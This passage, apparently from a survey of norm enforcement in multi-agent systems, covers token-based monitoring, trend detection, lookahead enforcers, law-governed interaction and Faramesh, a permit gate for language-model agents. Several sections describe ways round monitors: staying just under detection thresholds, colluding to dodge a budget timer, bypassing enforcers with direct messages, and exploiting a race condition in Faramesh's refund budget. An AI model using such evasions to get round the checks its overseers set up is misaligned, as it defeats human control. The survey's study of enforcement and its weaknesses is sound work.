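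The supply of tokens has to stay constant. Nobody volunteers to monitor when there are too many tokens, because nobody needs to earn more, and agents cannot afford to post when there are too few. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards, a run of good or bad luck among the monitors would change the supply. Instead, the poster pays a token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the monitor's reward.

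Alechina and colleagues analyse two settings. In the inadvertent setting, agents break the norm by accident and gain nothing from it. If there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and catch every violation. Each agent volunteers whenever its tokens fall below a threshold, and no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

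In the strategic setting, agents choose whether to submit good or bad posts, and a bad post is worth more to its author. This makes perfect enforcement impossible. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then have nothing to find, so they would skip the work and merely claim to have checked. Once nobody was checking, agents would again gain more by submitting bad posts.

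The solution is to tolerate a small rate of violations. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and an undetected bad post is worth κ > 1. The system has each post checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth (1/κ) × κ = 1 on average, the same as a good post, so authors have no reason to prefer either. The designer picks a target rate of bad posts, β*, and pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each one they find. If the observed rate β differs from the target, the system changes the probability of a check to 1 − β*/(βκ), which pushes the rate back toward the target.

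For example, suppose a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one and the target is one bad post in a hundred. The system has monitors check half of all posts and pays them 100 tokens for each violation they find. They catch half of the bad posts, so one post in 200 is a violation that readers see. The system needs some agents to keep breaking the norm, because otherwise the monitors would stop checking.

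Two agents might try to cheat by having one deliberately submit a bad post so that the other can collect the reward. This isn't profitable, because the system randomly picks both the monitor and the agent who funds the reward, so the partners are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. Sabotage is a bigger problem because, in the basic version, agents keep the token accounts themselves and the system stops if they disagree, so one agent can halt it by lying about the accounts. Alechina and colleagues suggest using known methods for reaching agreement when some agents lie, which work without cryptography as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

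In the simulations, the distribution of tokens remained stable with 1,000 agents, and it settled after about five rounds per agent even from an extreme starting point. But the simulated agents followed the prescribed strategy, so these runs do not show whether real agents would. The scheme also assumes that a monitor can prove a violation with evidence that others can check almost instantly, which is plausible for a copied image but much less so for "discrimination".

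### Detecting a harmful trend

Some harms build up from many small actions. If fifty programs each request slightly more of a shared resource than they need, no single request looks like a violation. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) presents a framework that monitors for such trends, traces them to the agents that caused them and intervenes.

At every step, each agent's software produces a 40-byte record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. The record contains observations and actions only as hashes (short digital fingerprints). Servers store the records and link two events if the earlier one statistically helps to predict the later one.

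To detect a trend, the framework follows a number Z, such as the inequality of the agents' rewards, and keeps a running score S:

S ← max(0, S + Z − μ₀ − δ)

Here μ₀ is the normal value of Z, and δ is an allowance for random variation. The framework raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h and then resets S to zero. Suppose inequality is normally 0.20, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. If inequality rises to 0.30 and stays there, S grows by 0.05 per step and the alarm goes off after 20 steps. If it rises only to 0.24, S stays at zero and there is no alarm. Alqithami assumes that hostile agents may know the detection thresholds, and agents who know the allowance can keep the rise they cause just below it.

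After an alarm, the framework divides responsibility among the agents. It finds every chain of links from an agent's actions to the event in question and gives a chain of n links the weight 0.8ⁿ, so closer causes count more. If A has one chain of one link and B has one chain of two, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, which makes A about 56% responsible and B about 44%. The framework can then reduce the rewards of the most responsible agents, install a small program that restricts their choices, or slow their communication.

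Alqithami tested this in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common fund. Most runs had 10, 50 or 100 agents and lasted 2,000 steps. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned faulty at step 200. The median delay before detection was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays was between 39 and 177 steps. The paper's theoretical part gives a median of nine steps, which does not match these results.

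When 10% of agents were faulty, the agent that the framework ranked as most responsible was faulty 97% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. The 97% figure excludes cases in which the framework produced no responsibility score.

Identifying the agents responsible did not stop most violations. In the resource game with 50 agents, none of them faulty, the violation rate fell from 75% to 63%. Nearly all of the improvement came from restricting the agents' choices, and reducing rewards alone made almost no difference. The benefit was smaller with 500 agents, where violations fell by 1.5% when no agents were faulty and by 4.1% when 5% were.

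Alqithami also tried a simple limit that blocked excessive requests. It eliminated violations by design, and the agents earned slightly more in total than under the framework. The limit works well because violations in these games are requests above a fixed level or contributions below a fixed level, which it can check. A trend detector should be more useful against collusion and other patterns that no limit on individual actions can rule out, but the games hardly test that.

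### Looking ahead

All of these monitors work on events that have already happened. To block a violation, an enforcer must act before it happens, and the last chance to do so may come several steps earlier. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies an enforcer that takes the history so far and returns the next states it will allow. Ideally, it should prevent all violations, leave lawful behaviour unrestricted and always give the agents a permitted move.

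In a warehouse version of their example, a vehicle that cannot stop or reverse comes to a junction. The left route passes through two ordinary aisles and ends in a forbidden zone. The right route leads to a loop where the vehicle can circle forever. An enforcer that looks three steps ahead detects the forbidden zone and closes the left route. An enforcer that looks only two steps ahead detects just the two aisles and lets the vehicle in. One step later the forbidden zone comes into range, but the vehicle has nowhere else to go, so the enforcer has no move to permit and the system deadlocks.

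The distance the enforcer must look ahead depends on the layout, and in the worst case it is the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. The enforcer can avoid this search by preparing a list of bad states in advance. It starts with the states that violate the norm, then keeps adding any state from which every move leads to a listed state, until there are none left to add. In the example, the list would contain the forbidden zone and both aisles before it. While the system runs, the enforcer then only has to look one step ahead and refuse any move to a listed state.

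Preparing the list takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of possible moves. That is manageable for one vehicle, but a state of the whole warehouse includes the position of every robot. Twenty robots on a hundred cells, at most one to a cell, can be arranged in about 10³⁹ ways. A practical enforcer must therefore simplify its model, for instance by treating each aisle separately.

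Enforcing a norm is much easier if agents can always stay where they are. Alechina and colleagues show that, for a norm against entering certain states, the enforcer then needs to look only one step ahead, provided the agents start in a safe state. A ground robot can usually wait while the enforcer finds it a route, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving.

Even an enforcer that looks ahead cannot directly enforce a duty without a deadline. A robot that must recharge "eventually" has not broken the rule at any given step, because it might still recharge later. The enforcer can only impose a stricter rule, such as recharging within 100 steps, which also rules out a robot that would have recharged at step 101.

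### Does a good enforcer need a model?

This kind of enforcer contains an explicit internal model of the warehouse, while the simple lock on the aisle only counts to one. A well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, seems to imply that both must contain a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, S, with an action, R. Together, S and R determine an outcome, Z. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

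H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it is not one of the best regulators. All the actions that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which makes its action a function of the system's state.

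Conant and Ashby call this function a model, but it is a very weak one. A gate welded shut always produces the same outcome, an empty aisle, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Its action is the same in every state, which still counts as a function of the state, so by the theorem's standard the gate is a model of the warehouse. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that causes a crash every time has zero outcome entropy too.

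John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes a related criticism and offers a repair. In the original theorem, the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't need to store a representation of it. Wentworth's regulator has only partial observations, X, and must store what it needs from them before it receives its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator that uses as little memory as possible must store P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the observations. This is a model in the ordinary sense, since the regulator can use it to answer questions that weren't specified in advance.

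The repaired theorem fits the two enforcers better. The lock performs one fixed task, so it needs to store only its count. An enforcer that must handle new norms, blocked aisles and unfamiliar robots has to store much more information, because it cannot predict which facts will matter.

### What agents know about the rules

Agents can also have internal models, which may include the norms and the enforcer. Norm-unaware agents ignore the norms, and an enforcer can predict how such a robot will behave from its route and speed alone.

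Other agents, such as those Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012), weigh their goals against norms and possible sanctions before they choose a plan. How well a sanction deters such an agent depends on how likely a violation is to be detected. Suppose a monitor enforced the £50 charge for entering an occupied aisle, with the detection rates that Criado and Such found for cameras in 20% of corridors. Cameras alone caught 11% of violations, so the expected charge would be £5.50. With inference the rate was 23%, so the expected charge would be £11.50. A robot with £8 to gain from entering would go ahead in the first case and wait in the second.

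An agent may also reason about what a norm is for. *Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999), by Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, argues that agents should be able to represent norms explicitly and sometimes break them intelligently. For example, a robot might enter an occupied aisle to push out a stalled robot that is blocking everyone. This violates the one-robot rule but serves the rule's purpose, which is to keep the aisle clear. However, the enforcer's sensors would record the same event if the robot were jumping the queue, and the enforcer cannot observe the robot's reasons, which it would need to tell the two cases apart.

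### When the enforcer's model is wrong

Criado and Such assume that every robot moves at every step unless the monitor has information that it stayed still. Suppose that robot 2's battery had died in office d. No camera would have recorded the robot, so the monitor would have inferred, as before, that it had gone to a or e, both of which were occupied, and would have wrongly reported a violation. In Bulling and colleagues' terms, the monitor would have ruled out the true history, which is how false alarms arise.

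Errors in a map can make a lookahead enforcer too lenient or too strict. If the map shows an exit that someone has blocked with pallets, the enforcer will let a vehicle into an aisle that it cannot leave lawfully. If the map leaves out a new exit, the enforcer will close a safe aisle. Only the first error leads to a violation, but the second may go unnoticed for longer because traffic takes another route and nothing reveals the mistake.

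A model of the agents' motives can also be wrong, but feedback limits the damage. In the token scheme, suppose the designer believes a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one, when it is worth four times as much. The system starts by checking half of all posts, so a bad post is worth ½ × 4 = 2 good ones on average, and every author prefers to submit one. As the rate of bad posts rises, the system checks more often, until authors are indifferent at a checking rate of 75%. Under the scheme's formula, the checking rate reaches 75% when the rate of bad posts is twice the target. If the designer had fixed the checking rate at half, nearly every post would have been bad.

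An enforcer can also allow for mistakes by keeping several models at once, such as one map with the exit open and one with it blocked. It can require that an agent broke the norm in every model before penalising it, and that a vehicle has a lawful way out in every model before letting it into an aisle. Both policies are cautious, but the first leaves some violators unpenalised, and the second turns away some vehicles that would have had a lawful way out.

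## Blocking a forbidden action before it happens

Predicting a violation helps only if the enforcer can still stop it, so the enforcer needs a gate between the agent's decision and the decision's effect, like the gates on the warehouse aisle. When a request arrives, the enforcer checks its stored information about the current state and decides whether to allow the action. The slide deck *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists three requirements for such an enforcer: it must take control at every event the policy covers, block any event that would break the policy, and be impossible to tamper with. Examples of such gates include limits on trading orders, checks on robots' motors, and a general design for programs that exchange messages.

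### One law and many enforcers

In *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), Minsky and Ungureanu consider programs written and run by different organisations, which have little reason to trust each other to follow a common rule. They give each agent its own enforcer, much as each trader in an electronic institution has a governor, and load the same rules, called the law, into every enforcer. The usual remedy had been to pass every message through a central coordinator, which slows down as the group grows and stops everything if it fails.

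The law applies to regulated events. The two basic ones are an agent sending a message and a message arriving for an agent. Others occur when a deadline passes or an operation fails. The enforcer also keeps a control state for its agent, a short list of facts such as the agent's role or remaining budget. The agent cannot access this list directly.

When an event occurs, the enforcer applies the law to the event and the control state. The result is a ruling, a list of operations such as updating the control state, forwarding a message or delivering it. If the list is empty, nothing happens, and this is how the enforcer blocks a message. Minsky (2018), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, writes the law as a function:

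E × S → S × O*

E is the set of events, S is the set of possible control states, and O* is the set of all finite sequences of operations. For every event and state, the law gives exactly one new state and one sequence of operations, so it cannot contradict itself, though it can still fail to do what its author intended.

Each enforcer can rule without information from the others, because a ruling depends only on one event and the control state of one agent. A message from agent X to agent Y goes first to X's enforcer, which rules on the sending, and then to Y's enforcer, which rules on the arrival. X's enforcer attaches a hash of its law to the message, and Y's enforcer accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law. Each enforcer processes its agent's events one at a time.

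### A query budget in numbers

Minsky and Ungureanu's main example is a database that many clients share. To prevent overload, each query costs one unit of budget. A designated regulator hands out the budget, and clients can pass some of theirs to each other. The law has five rules:

1. The regulator may send anyone the message giveBudget(v).
2. A client may send moveBudget(v) if v is not negative and the client has at least v units. Its enforcer subtracts v and forwards the message as giveBudget(v).
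3. When giveBudget(v) arrives, the recipient's enforcer adds v to the recipient's budget.
4. A client with a positive budget may send a query. Its enforcer subtracts one unit and forwards the query.
5. When a query arrives, the database's enforcer delivers it.

Suppose clients X and Y both start with nothing.

| Event | What the enforcers do | X has | Y has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator sends X giveBudget(5) | Forward it; add 5 to X | 5 | 0 |
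| X sends a query | Subtract 1; forward it | 4 | 0 |
| X sends Y moveBudget(3) | Subtract 3 from X; add 3 to Y | 1 | 3 |
| X sends a query | Subtract 1; forward it | 0 | 3 |
| X sends another query | Nothing | 0 | 3 |
| X sends Y giveBudget(100) | Nothing, because X is not the regulator | 0 | 3 |

The regulator issued five units, the clients have spent two, and Y has the other three. No message that X or Y can send will increase the total. The requirement that v is not negative stops one client from taking another's budget. Without it, X could send Y moveBudget(−3), which would raise X's budget to three and reduce Y's to zero.

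The budget turns a limit on the whole database into separate balances that each enforcer can check alone, which makes the design fast. Minsky and Ungureanu calculate that a central coordinator needing 2 milliseconds per message would be overloaded at 500 messages a second, while n enforcers sharing the traffic from n agents evenly could handle up to 500n. If the enforcers run on the agents' own computers, they should make a message over a long-distance network take about 2% longer, whereas a central coordinator would double the time.

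These estimates assume that an enforcer can produce a ruling in 1 millisecond. The prototype needed 3.5 milliseconds, which makes the overhead about 7%. (Minsky later put the time at about 50 microseconds, based on measurements made around 2000.) Running an enforcer on the client's own computer is faster but less secure, because the client can tamper with it. If a trusted organisation runs the enforcers elsewhere on the internet, a message must make three long trips instead of one and takes about three times as long.

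### When a message fails or a deadline passes

If X transfers three units to Y while Y's enforcer is down, the units disappear under the five rules because X's enforcer has already subtracted them. Minsky and Ungureanu therefore add a rule that if the enforcer cannot forward a giveBudget message, it restores the sender's budget and notifies the sender. The new rule covers only budget transfers, so a client whose query never reaches the database still loses the unit it spent.

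Another addition reclaims budget that clients aren't using. When budget arrives, the client's enforcer starts a ten-second timer, which restarts with every query. If the timer runs out, the enforcer returns the remaining budget to the regulator. An ordinary filter can't make an agent perform a duty, but the enforcer can perform this one itself because the budget exists only in its records.

Clients can get around the timer by cooperating. X receives some budget and passes it to Y after nine seconds. When X's timer runs out a second later, X has nothing to return. Y passes the budget back after another nine seconds, which starts a new timer for X. They can repeat this indefinitely without making a query. The fault is in the law, which permits each of these messages, so the enforcers cannot correct it.

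### Violations the design does not address

Nobody has to send messages under the law, but the budget works because the database accepts only queries sent under the law. Minsky and Ungureanu also limit their paper to accidental violations, such as those caused by a bug. If agents may be malicious, someone must certify the enforcers and the computers they run on, and the enforcers must sign their messages to each other. The law also covers only messages, so the enforcers won't stop X from wasting its queries on useless questions.

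An agent can also bypass its enforcer and send a message directly over the internet. Minsky calls this rogue communication and argues that a budget law can still work despite it. For example, the services in a company get credit for the orders they fill, but the budget office accepts reports of income only under the budget law. A service that took an order outside the law would get no credit. Services therefore accept only lawful orders, and clients have to stay within their budgets to place them.

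The argument is convincing as long as the services want the credit. It doesn't cover a service that accepts some other payment in private, and Minsky acknowledges that an agent could use a direct message to leak information to a forbidden website. A single organisation that runs the whole network can block all direct messages with firewalls, but agents from different owners on the open internet have no such network.

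### What a monitor can enforce

Some norms cannot be enforced by any gate of a given type, however well it is built. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a program run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) restate this result as two conditions. First, the sequence of actions in a run must be enough to determine whether the run complies. Second, nothing bad may happen at any stage of a compliant run. A violation therefore occurs at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can make the run compliant.

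The rule "no query without budget" meets both conditions. Another rule might require a lender to give each applicant the answer it would have given someone of another race. That rule fails the first condition, because the monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place.

A rule that a shop's software must either both charge the customer and ship the goods or do neither fails the second condition. Once the software has charged the customer, the run breaks the rule if it ends there but complies if the goods go out. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good option, because halting between the charge and the shipment causes a violation, and halting before the charge prevents a sale that might have complied with the rule.

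Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analyse monitors that can not only halt a program but also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could hold back the charge until the software orders the shipment, and then carry out both. It can therefore enforce some norms that are not safety properties. But the method fails if the software needs a payment confirmation before it can order the shipment, because the software would be waiting for the charge that the monitor is holding back.

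The enforcers in law-governed interaction also have these extra powers. They replace a moveBudget message with a giveBudget message and return unused budget without a request from the client.

### Events that no gate can stop

A gate also has no power over events that don't pass through it. In 1987, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham divided a system's events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. They showed that a supervisor can hold a system to exactly the permitted behaviour only if that behaviour satisfies this condition:

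K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

L is the set of all event sequences the system can produce. K̄ is the set of permitted sequences, including their unfinished beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. K̄Σᵤ contains every permitted sequence with one uncontrollable event added at the end. The condition requires any such sequence that the system can produce to be permitted too, so no uncontrollable event may lead from permitted to forbidden behaviour.

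Suppose the warehouse allows robots to carry strapped or loose crates through the aisle but forbids dropping them. The lock can keep a robot out of the aisle, but it cannot stop a loose crate from falling. A robot with a loose crate can therefore go from permitted to forbidden behaviour without another check at the lock, so the condition fails. If the warehouse bans loose crates from the aisle, and strapped crates never fall, the condition holds. However, the lock then keeps out many robots whose loose crates would not have fallen.

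Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a largest part of the permitted behaviour that satisfies the condition, so a supervisor never has to forbid more than necessary. In some systems, though, that part is empty. Computing this largest part resembles the backward search for bad states that a lookahead enforcer uses, except that a state is bad if even one uncontrollable event leads from it to a bad state.

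Basin and colleagues bring the same distinction into Schneider's setting by separating actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, an enforcer can observe that ten seconds have passed but cannot prevent time from passing. It also cannot make a client send a payment on time by blocking other messages. It can only act after the deadline, as the budget law does when it returns unused units.

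### Commands and physical states

A room's temperature depends partly on the weather and the people inside, which a gate cannot control. Ghoroghi gives an invented example of an office building on a summer afternoon. At 13:20, the electricity grid's agent asks for a 120-kilowatt cut in power use between 14:00 and 16:00. The building operator's agent proposes letting the chilled water in the cooling system run three degrees warmer. The building's rules don't allow any occupied room to exceed 28°C.

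The enforcer uses a thermal model to predict a peak of 27.5°C, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees at 95% confidence. For this rule it must use the upper end of that range, 28.7°C, so it refuses the command. The operator's agent then proposes a rise of two degrees, with extra cooling beforehand. This lowers the predicted peak to 26.7°C and the upper end to 27.9°C, and the enforcer accepts the proposal 47 seconds after the grid's request.

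The gate is certain to stop the first command, but the rooms may still pass 28°C if the model is wrong by more than its stated margin. Ghoroghi notes that the margins of such models are commonly larger than 1.2 degrees, and a margin of 1.4 degrees would have ruled out the second plan too. Even when the gate refuses a plan, the building keeps running on its standing schedule, and the rooms could still overheat if the weather is hot enough.

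When several agents share a physical limit, each has a reason to ask first, because a command that lets the rooms warm up reduces how much the next command can warm them. The query budget avoids this race by dividing the database's capacity among the clients in advance. A building could divide its spare cooling in a similar way, but the amount changes with the weather, and Ghoroghi leaves open which rule to use for sharing it.

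Mistaken refusals are also harder to detect than mistaken permissions, because a thermometer can reveal the effect of a command that was wrongly permitted, but nobody can measure what a refused command would have done. Ghoroghi suggests running the refused plan through a more detailed model afterward, using the actual weather and occupancy.

### Faramesh, a gate for software agents

Language-model agents can now issue refunds, deploy code and change access rights. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate for such actions and presents it as a layer that existing agent systems lack. The basic principle is the one Minsky and Ungureanu used in 2000, which is to apply a fixed rule to each request and a stored state before anything happens. *Faramesh* mainly adds a step that puts requests into a standard form.

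Agents may describe the same action differently. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a tool call with the environment set to "prod" should get the same ruling, so Faramesh first converts them into identical records. It computes a hash of the record, then evaluates the action against the policy and the current state. The ruling is permit, defer or deny. A deferred action waits for further information, such as a person's approval. Faramesh adds the approval to the state and evaluates the action again, rather than releasing it directly.

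The gate logs each decision. If it allows the action, it also issues a signed permit tied to the action's hash, and the tool should not run without one. An agent cannot use a permit for a €20 refund to make a €2,000 refund, because the two actions have different hashes.

Fatmi requires the gate to have five properties, which the paper calls invariants:

- No action with outside effects can run without a decision from the gate.
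- The same action, policy and state always lead to the same decision.
- The decision does not depend on which communication protocol carried the request.
- The log contains enough information to repeat a decision later or to test it against a different policy.
- If the gate crashes, times out or lacks information, the action does not run.

The last property is called failing closed. It is a sensible default for refunds, where a delay does little harm. But if an agent is trying to shut down a leaking pump, blocking the command may cause the damage the gate is meant to prevent.

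Fatmi measured the gate's speed on a single Apple M1 computer with 256 policies. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. Evaluating the policy was the slowest step, with a median of 0.94 milliseconds, followed by recording the decision (0.71) and standardising the request (0.42). This delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model's output.

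Fatmi also tried to bypass the gate with 10,000 direct tool calls, 10,000 attempts through alternative software and 10,000 attempts with a reused permit. None of these attempts succeeded. When 64 workers submitted a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice. The gate denied or deferred all 200 requests in a test of timeouts and emergency stops.

Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Coverage is defined as the share of execution attempts that did not lead to an execution without a valid permit. Taken literally, the figure means that seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so it may include attempts that the tool rejected, but under the definition those attempts should count as covered.

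A more basic limitation is that the tool in these tests was built to require a permit, so the results show only that the check works where it is installed. A company would have to install it on every route to every tool, and Fatmi acknowledges that the guarantee fails if even one route is left open.

Faramesh is also weaker than the query budget in one important respect. According to Fatmi's implementation notes, the system updates running totals, such as money spent, only after it has permitted an action. Suppose €100 remains for refunds and two agents request €60 and €70 at the same time. Both evaluations may find €100 available. If so, the gate permits both refunds and the company pays out €130. The protection against duplicates doesn't help, because the two refunds are different actions with different hashes.

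In law-governed interaction, the enforcer deducts from the client's budget and forwards the message in one uninterrupted step, so the client can't spend the same unit twice. Fatmi argues that removing every race condition of this kind would require locking the state of the whole system. A refund budget needs much less, because the gate could reserve the €60 before issuing the permit and release it if the refund fails.

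### Can observing effects replace authorisation?

Many companies monitor their agents by logging what they do and raising an alarm if something looks wrong. Fatmi argues that this can never replace a gate, however detailed the logs are. An action is logged only after it has taken effect, so logging cannot prevent anything. If the logging system fails, the agents carry on unobserved. In the log, an action that a gate would have refused may look just like one it would have permitted. A log of effects also omits refused actions, because they had no effects.

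The argument about prevention is correct, and decisive when the harm is permanent. If an agent publishes a patient's records, an alarm one second later is too late. However, the argument follows almost directly from Fatmi's definition of observation as something that starts only once the effect has occurred. The paper lists which of the required properties logging and the gate each have, but it does not measure how much harm either would prevent.

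Other norms do not require every violation to be prevented. A company that can cancel a mistaken order within a minute may lose little by checking orders after they go through. The prospect of a penalty can also deter violations that the system does not block. Some norms concern results that nobody can know in advance, such as a rule against rolling a six on a die, so an enforcer can apply them only after observing the result.

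It is also too strong to say, as Fatmi does, that even perfect logs cannot show whether an action would have been allowed under a different policy. That is true of a log that records only effects, but if a log also contains the full request and the relevant state, an auditor can apply a new policy to every action that ran. The auditor still could not tell what the original gate decided, or which requests it refused, unless the gate recorded that too.

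Authorising an action does not remove the need to check what the tool actually did. Fatmi's log proves which decision the gate made, but not whether the tool carried it out correctly. If the gate permits a refund of €60 and a faulty payment program sends €600, the log will show a correct decision, and the error will appear only on the bank statement.

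## Dividing enforcement and rule-making among several controlling parties

The lock on the warehouse aisle works because one program observes every robot and controls both gates. A and B must both trust that program, and they may not want to. A central enforcer may also become overloaded or break down, and privacy rules may forbid anyone to gather all the data in one place (Testerink, 2017, *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*).

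Suppose, then, that each firm runs its own enforcer. Agents under law-governed interaction also have separate enforcers, but those all apply the same law. A and B may disagree about the rules, and either may want to change them later. Even if they agree on "one robot at a time", neither enforcer can ensure this alone, because each observes and stops only its own firm's robots.

### Why two separate enforcers cannot share the aisle

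Assume that the enforcers exchange no messages. Assume also that A's enforcer lets a robot in after some record x of earlier trips by A's robots, and that B's enforcer does so after some record y of earlier trips by B's robots.

Suppose A's robots make all the trips in x, one at a time, while B's stay away, and then B's robots make all the trips in y. The aisle is now empty. A's next robot requests entry, and A's enforcer opens the gate because it has observed exactly x. While that robot is inside, B's next robot requests entry. B's enforcer has observed exactly y, so it opens the gate too, and the robots meet in the middle.

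Better programming cannot help, because an enforcer's decision can depend only on what it has observed. The only safe design without communication is default refusal, in which at least one enforcer turns away every robot. If B's enforcer does this, only A can use the aisle. A timetable that gives A the even minutes and B the odd ones does not contradict the proof, because it relies on a clock that both enforcers observe. The timetable also fails if a robot's battery dies in the aisle just before the minute ends.

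A token solves the problem with very little communication. The firms create one digital token, and only the enforcer holding it may let a robot in, provided none of that enforcer's robots is already inside. The enforcer may pass the token on only when all its robots are out.

| Event | Token holder | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| A's robot asks to enter; A's enforcer opens the gate | A | A's robot |
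| B's robot asks to enter; B's enforcer refuses and requests the token | A | A's robot |
| A's robot leaves; A's enforcer sends the token | B | Nobody |
| B's enforcer opens the gate for its waiting robot | B | B's robot |

A firm can have a robot in the aisle only while it holds the single token, so the two firms can never have robots there at the same time. While the token is in transit, neither enforcer opens a gate.

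The token can still get lost, and then nobody may enter until someone issues a new one. If the old token turns up later, there will be two in circulation. B also relies on A's enforcer to follow the rules, since it could hold the token for too long or let a robot in without it.

### When each enforcer observes enough

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for separate enforcers to succeed. An essential part of it is co-observability, which requires that whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one enforcer can both block it and determine from its own observations that it is unlawful. An enforcer that cannot determine this permits the event, which goes ahead unless another enforcer blocks it.

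Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, state the condition formally. Take any lawful sequence of events s and any event σ that could physically come next but would be unlawful. Some enforcer i that can block σ must satisfy:

Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s))σ ∩ K̄ = ∅

Pᵢ(s) is the part of s that enforcer i observes, and Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s)) is the set of all sequences that the enforcer cannot distinguish from s. As before, K̄ is the set of lawful sequences. The formula means that σ would be unlawful after every sequence in that indistinguishable set.

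In the aisle example, let s be "B's robot enters" and σ be "A's robot enters". Only A's enforcer can block σ, but after s it has observed nothing, so it cannot tell the occupied aisle from an empty one, where σ would be lawful. The condition therefore fails. It holds if each enforcer also learns of the other firm's entries and exits.

The firms could instead share control and keep their information to themselves. B's enforcer would close A's gate whenever B's robot was inside, and A's enforcer would do the same to B. This satisfies the condition without any messages, as long as two robots never enter at the same instant. But each firm could also lock the other out whenever it liked.

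Komenda and Masopust develop the first remedy. In one of their examples, a tunnel is blocked, and enforcers on the streets leading to it must close them even though they observe nothing wrong. Their method adds events from other enforcers to each enforcer's observations until the overall rule splits into local parts, then computes an enforcer for each part. The result satisfies co-observability but may forbid some lawful behaviour unless the system meets further conditions.

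### What an algorithm can decide

Designers would like to know whether suitable enforcers exist before they build anything. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) gives a fairly fast test for two enforcers that must allow exactly the lawful behaviour. The test searches for a sequence after which an event is unlawful and, for each enforcer that could block the event, another sequence that looks the same to that enforcer but after which the event is lawful. If no such combination exists, the rule is co-observable.

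The search covers combinations of three states from a model of the lawful behaviour and one from a model of the physical system. If each model has 100 states, there are at most about 100 million combinations. The number grows with the fourth power of the models' size, so the search is manageable for small systems. However, Rudie and Willems also showed that no comparably fast algorithm can always construct the enforcers once the test has shown that they exist.

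The test becomes much harder as the number of enforcers grows. Rohloff and Lafortune (2003), in *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, report that it is then PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. They also survey a more flexible version, in which the designer specifies behaviour that the enforcers must allow and a wider range that they may allow. An algorithm can decide whether two suitable enforcers exist, but if the designer also requires that every run can still reach completion, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

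Communication doesn't automatically make the question easier. Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems With Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, proved a different formulation of the problem undecidable, both without communication and with messages that can take arbitrarily long to arrive. *On Solvability of a Decentralized Supervisory Control Problem With Communication* (2009) showed that another version is undecidable in general. That version is decidable if at most a fixed number of events can happen while a message is in transit, or if every cycle in the system includes an event that all enforcers observe.

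The rule for combining enforcers' decisions matters too. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considers two observers that each send one bit to a central program. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can decide whether suitable observers exist if the program permits an event only when both bits are 1, or whenever at least one is. Yin proved that no algorithm can decide this if the program permits the event only when the bits differ. Under the two older rules, changing a bit from 0 to 1 can never turn a permission into a refusal, and the known algorithms rely on this. Yin notes that limiting each observer's memory would leave a finite number of designs, which a computer could in principle try one by one.

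Engineers can still solve particular cases, as the token shows. The results are mainly a reason to choose simple arrangements, such as a limit on message delays and a rule that any enforcer may block. In *Control of Distributed Systems*, van Schuppen, Boutin and colleagues (2011) go further and recommend a coordinator, because local enforcers often cannot meet shared objectives even when they communicate. For the two firms, that would mean going back to something like the lock.

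### When the parties' rules conflict

Suppose A's contract with an ice-cream maker obliges A's robots to enter the aisle within a minute of arriving, and the warehouse forbids entry while another robot is inside. These rules are compatible until B's robot takes two minutes to cross, and then A's robot must break one of them.

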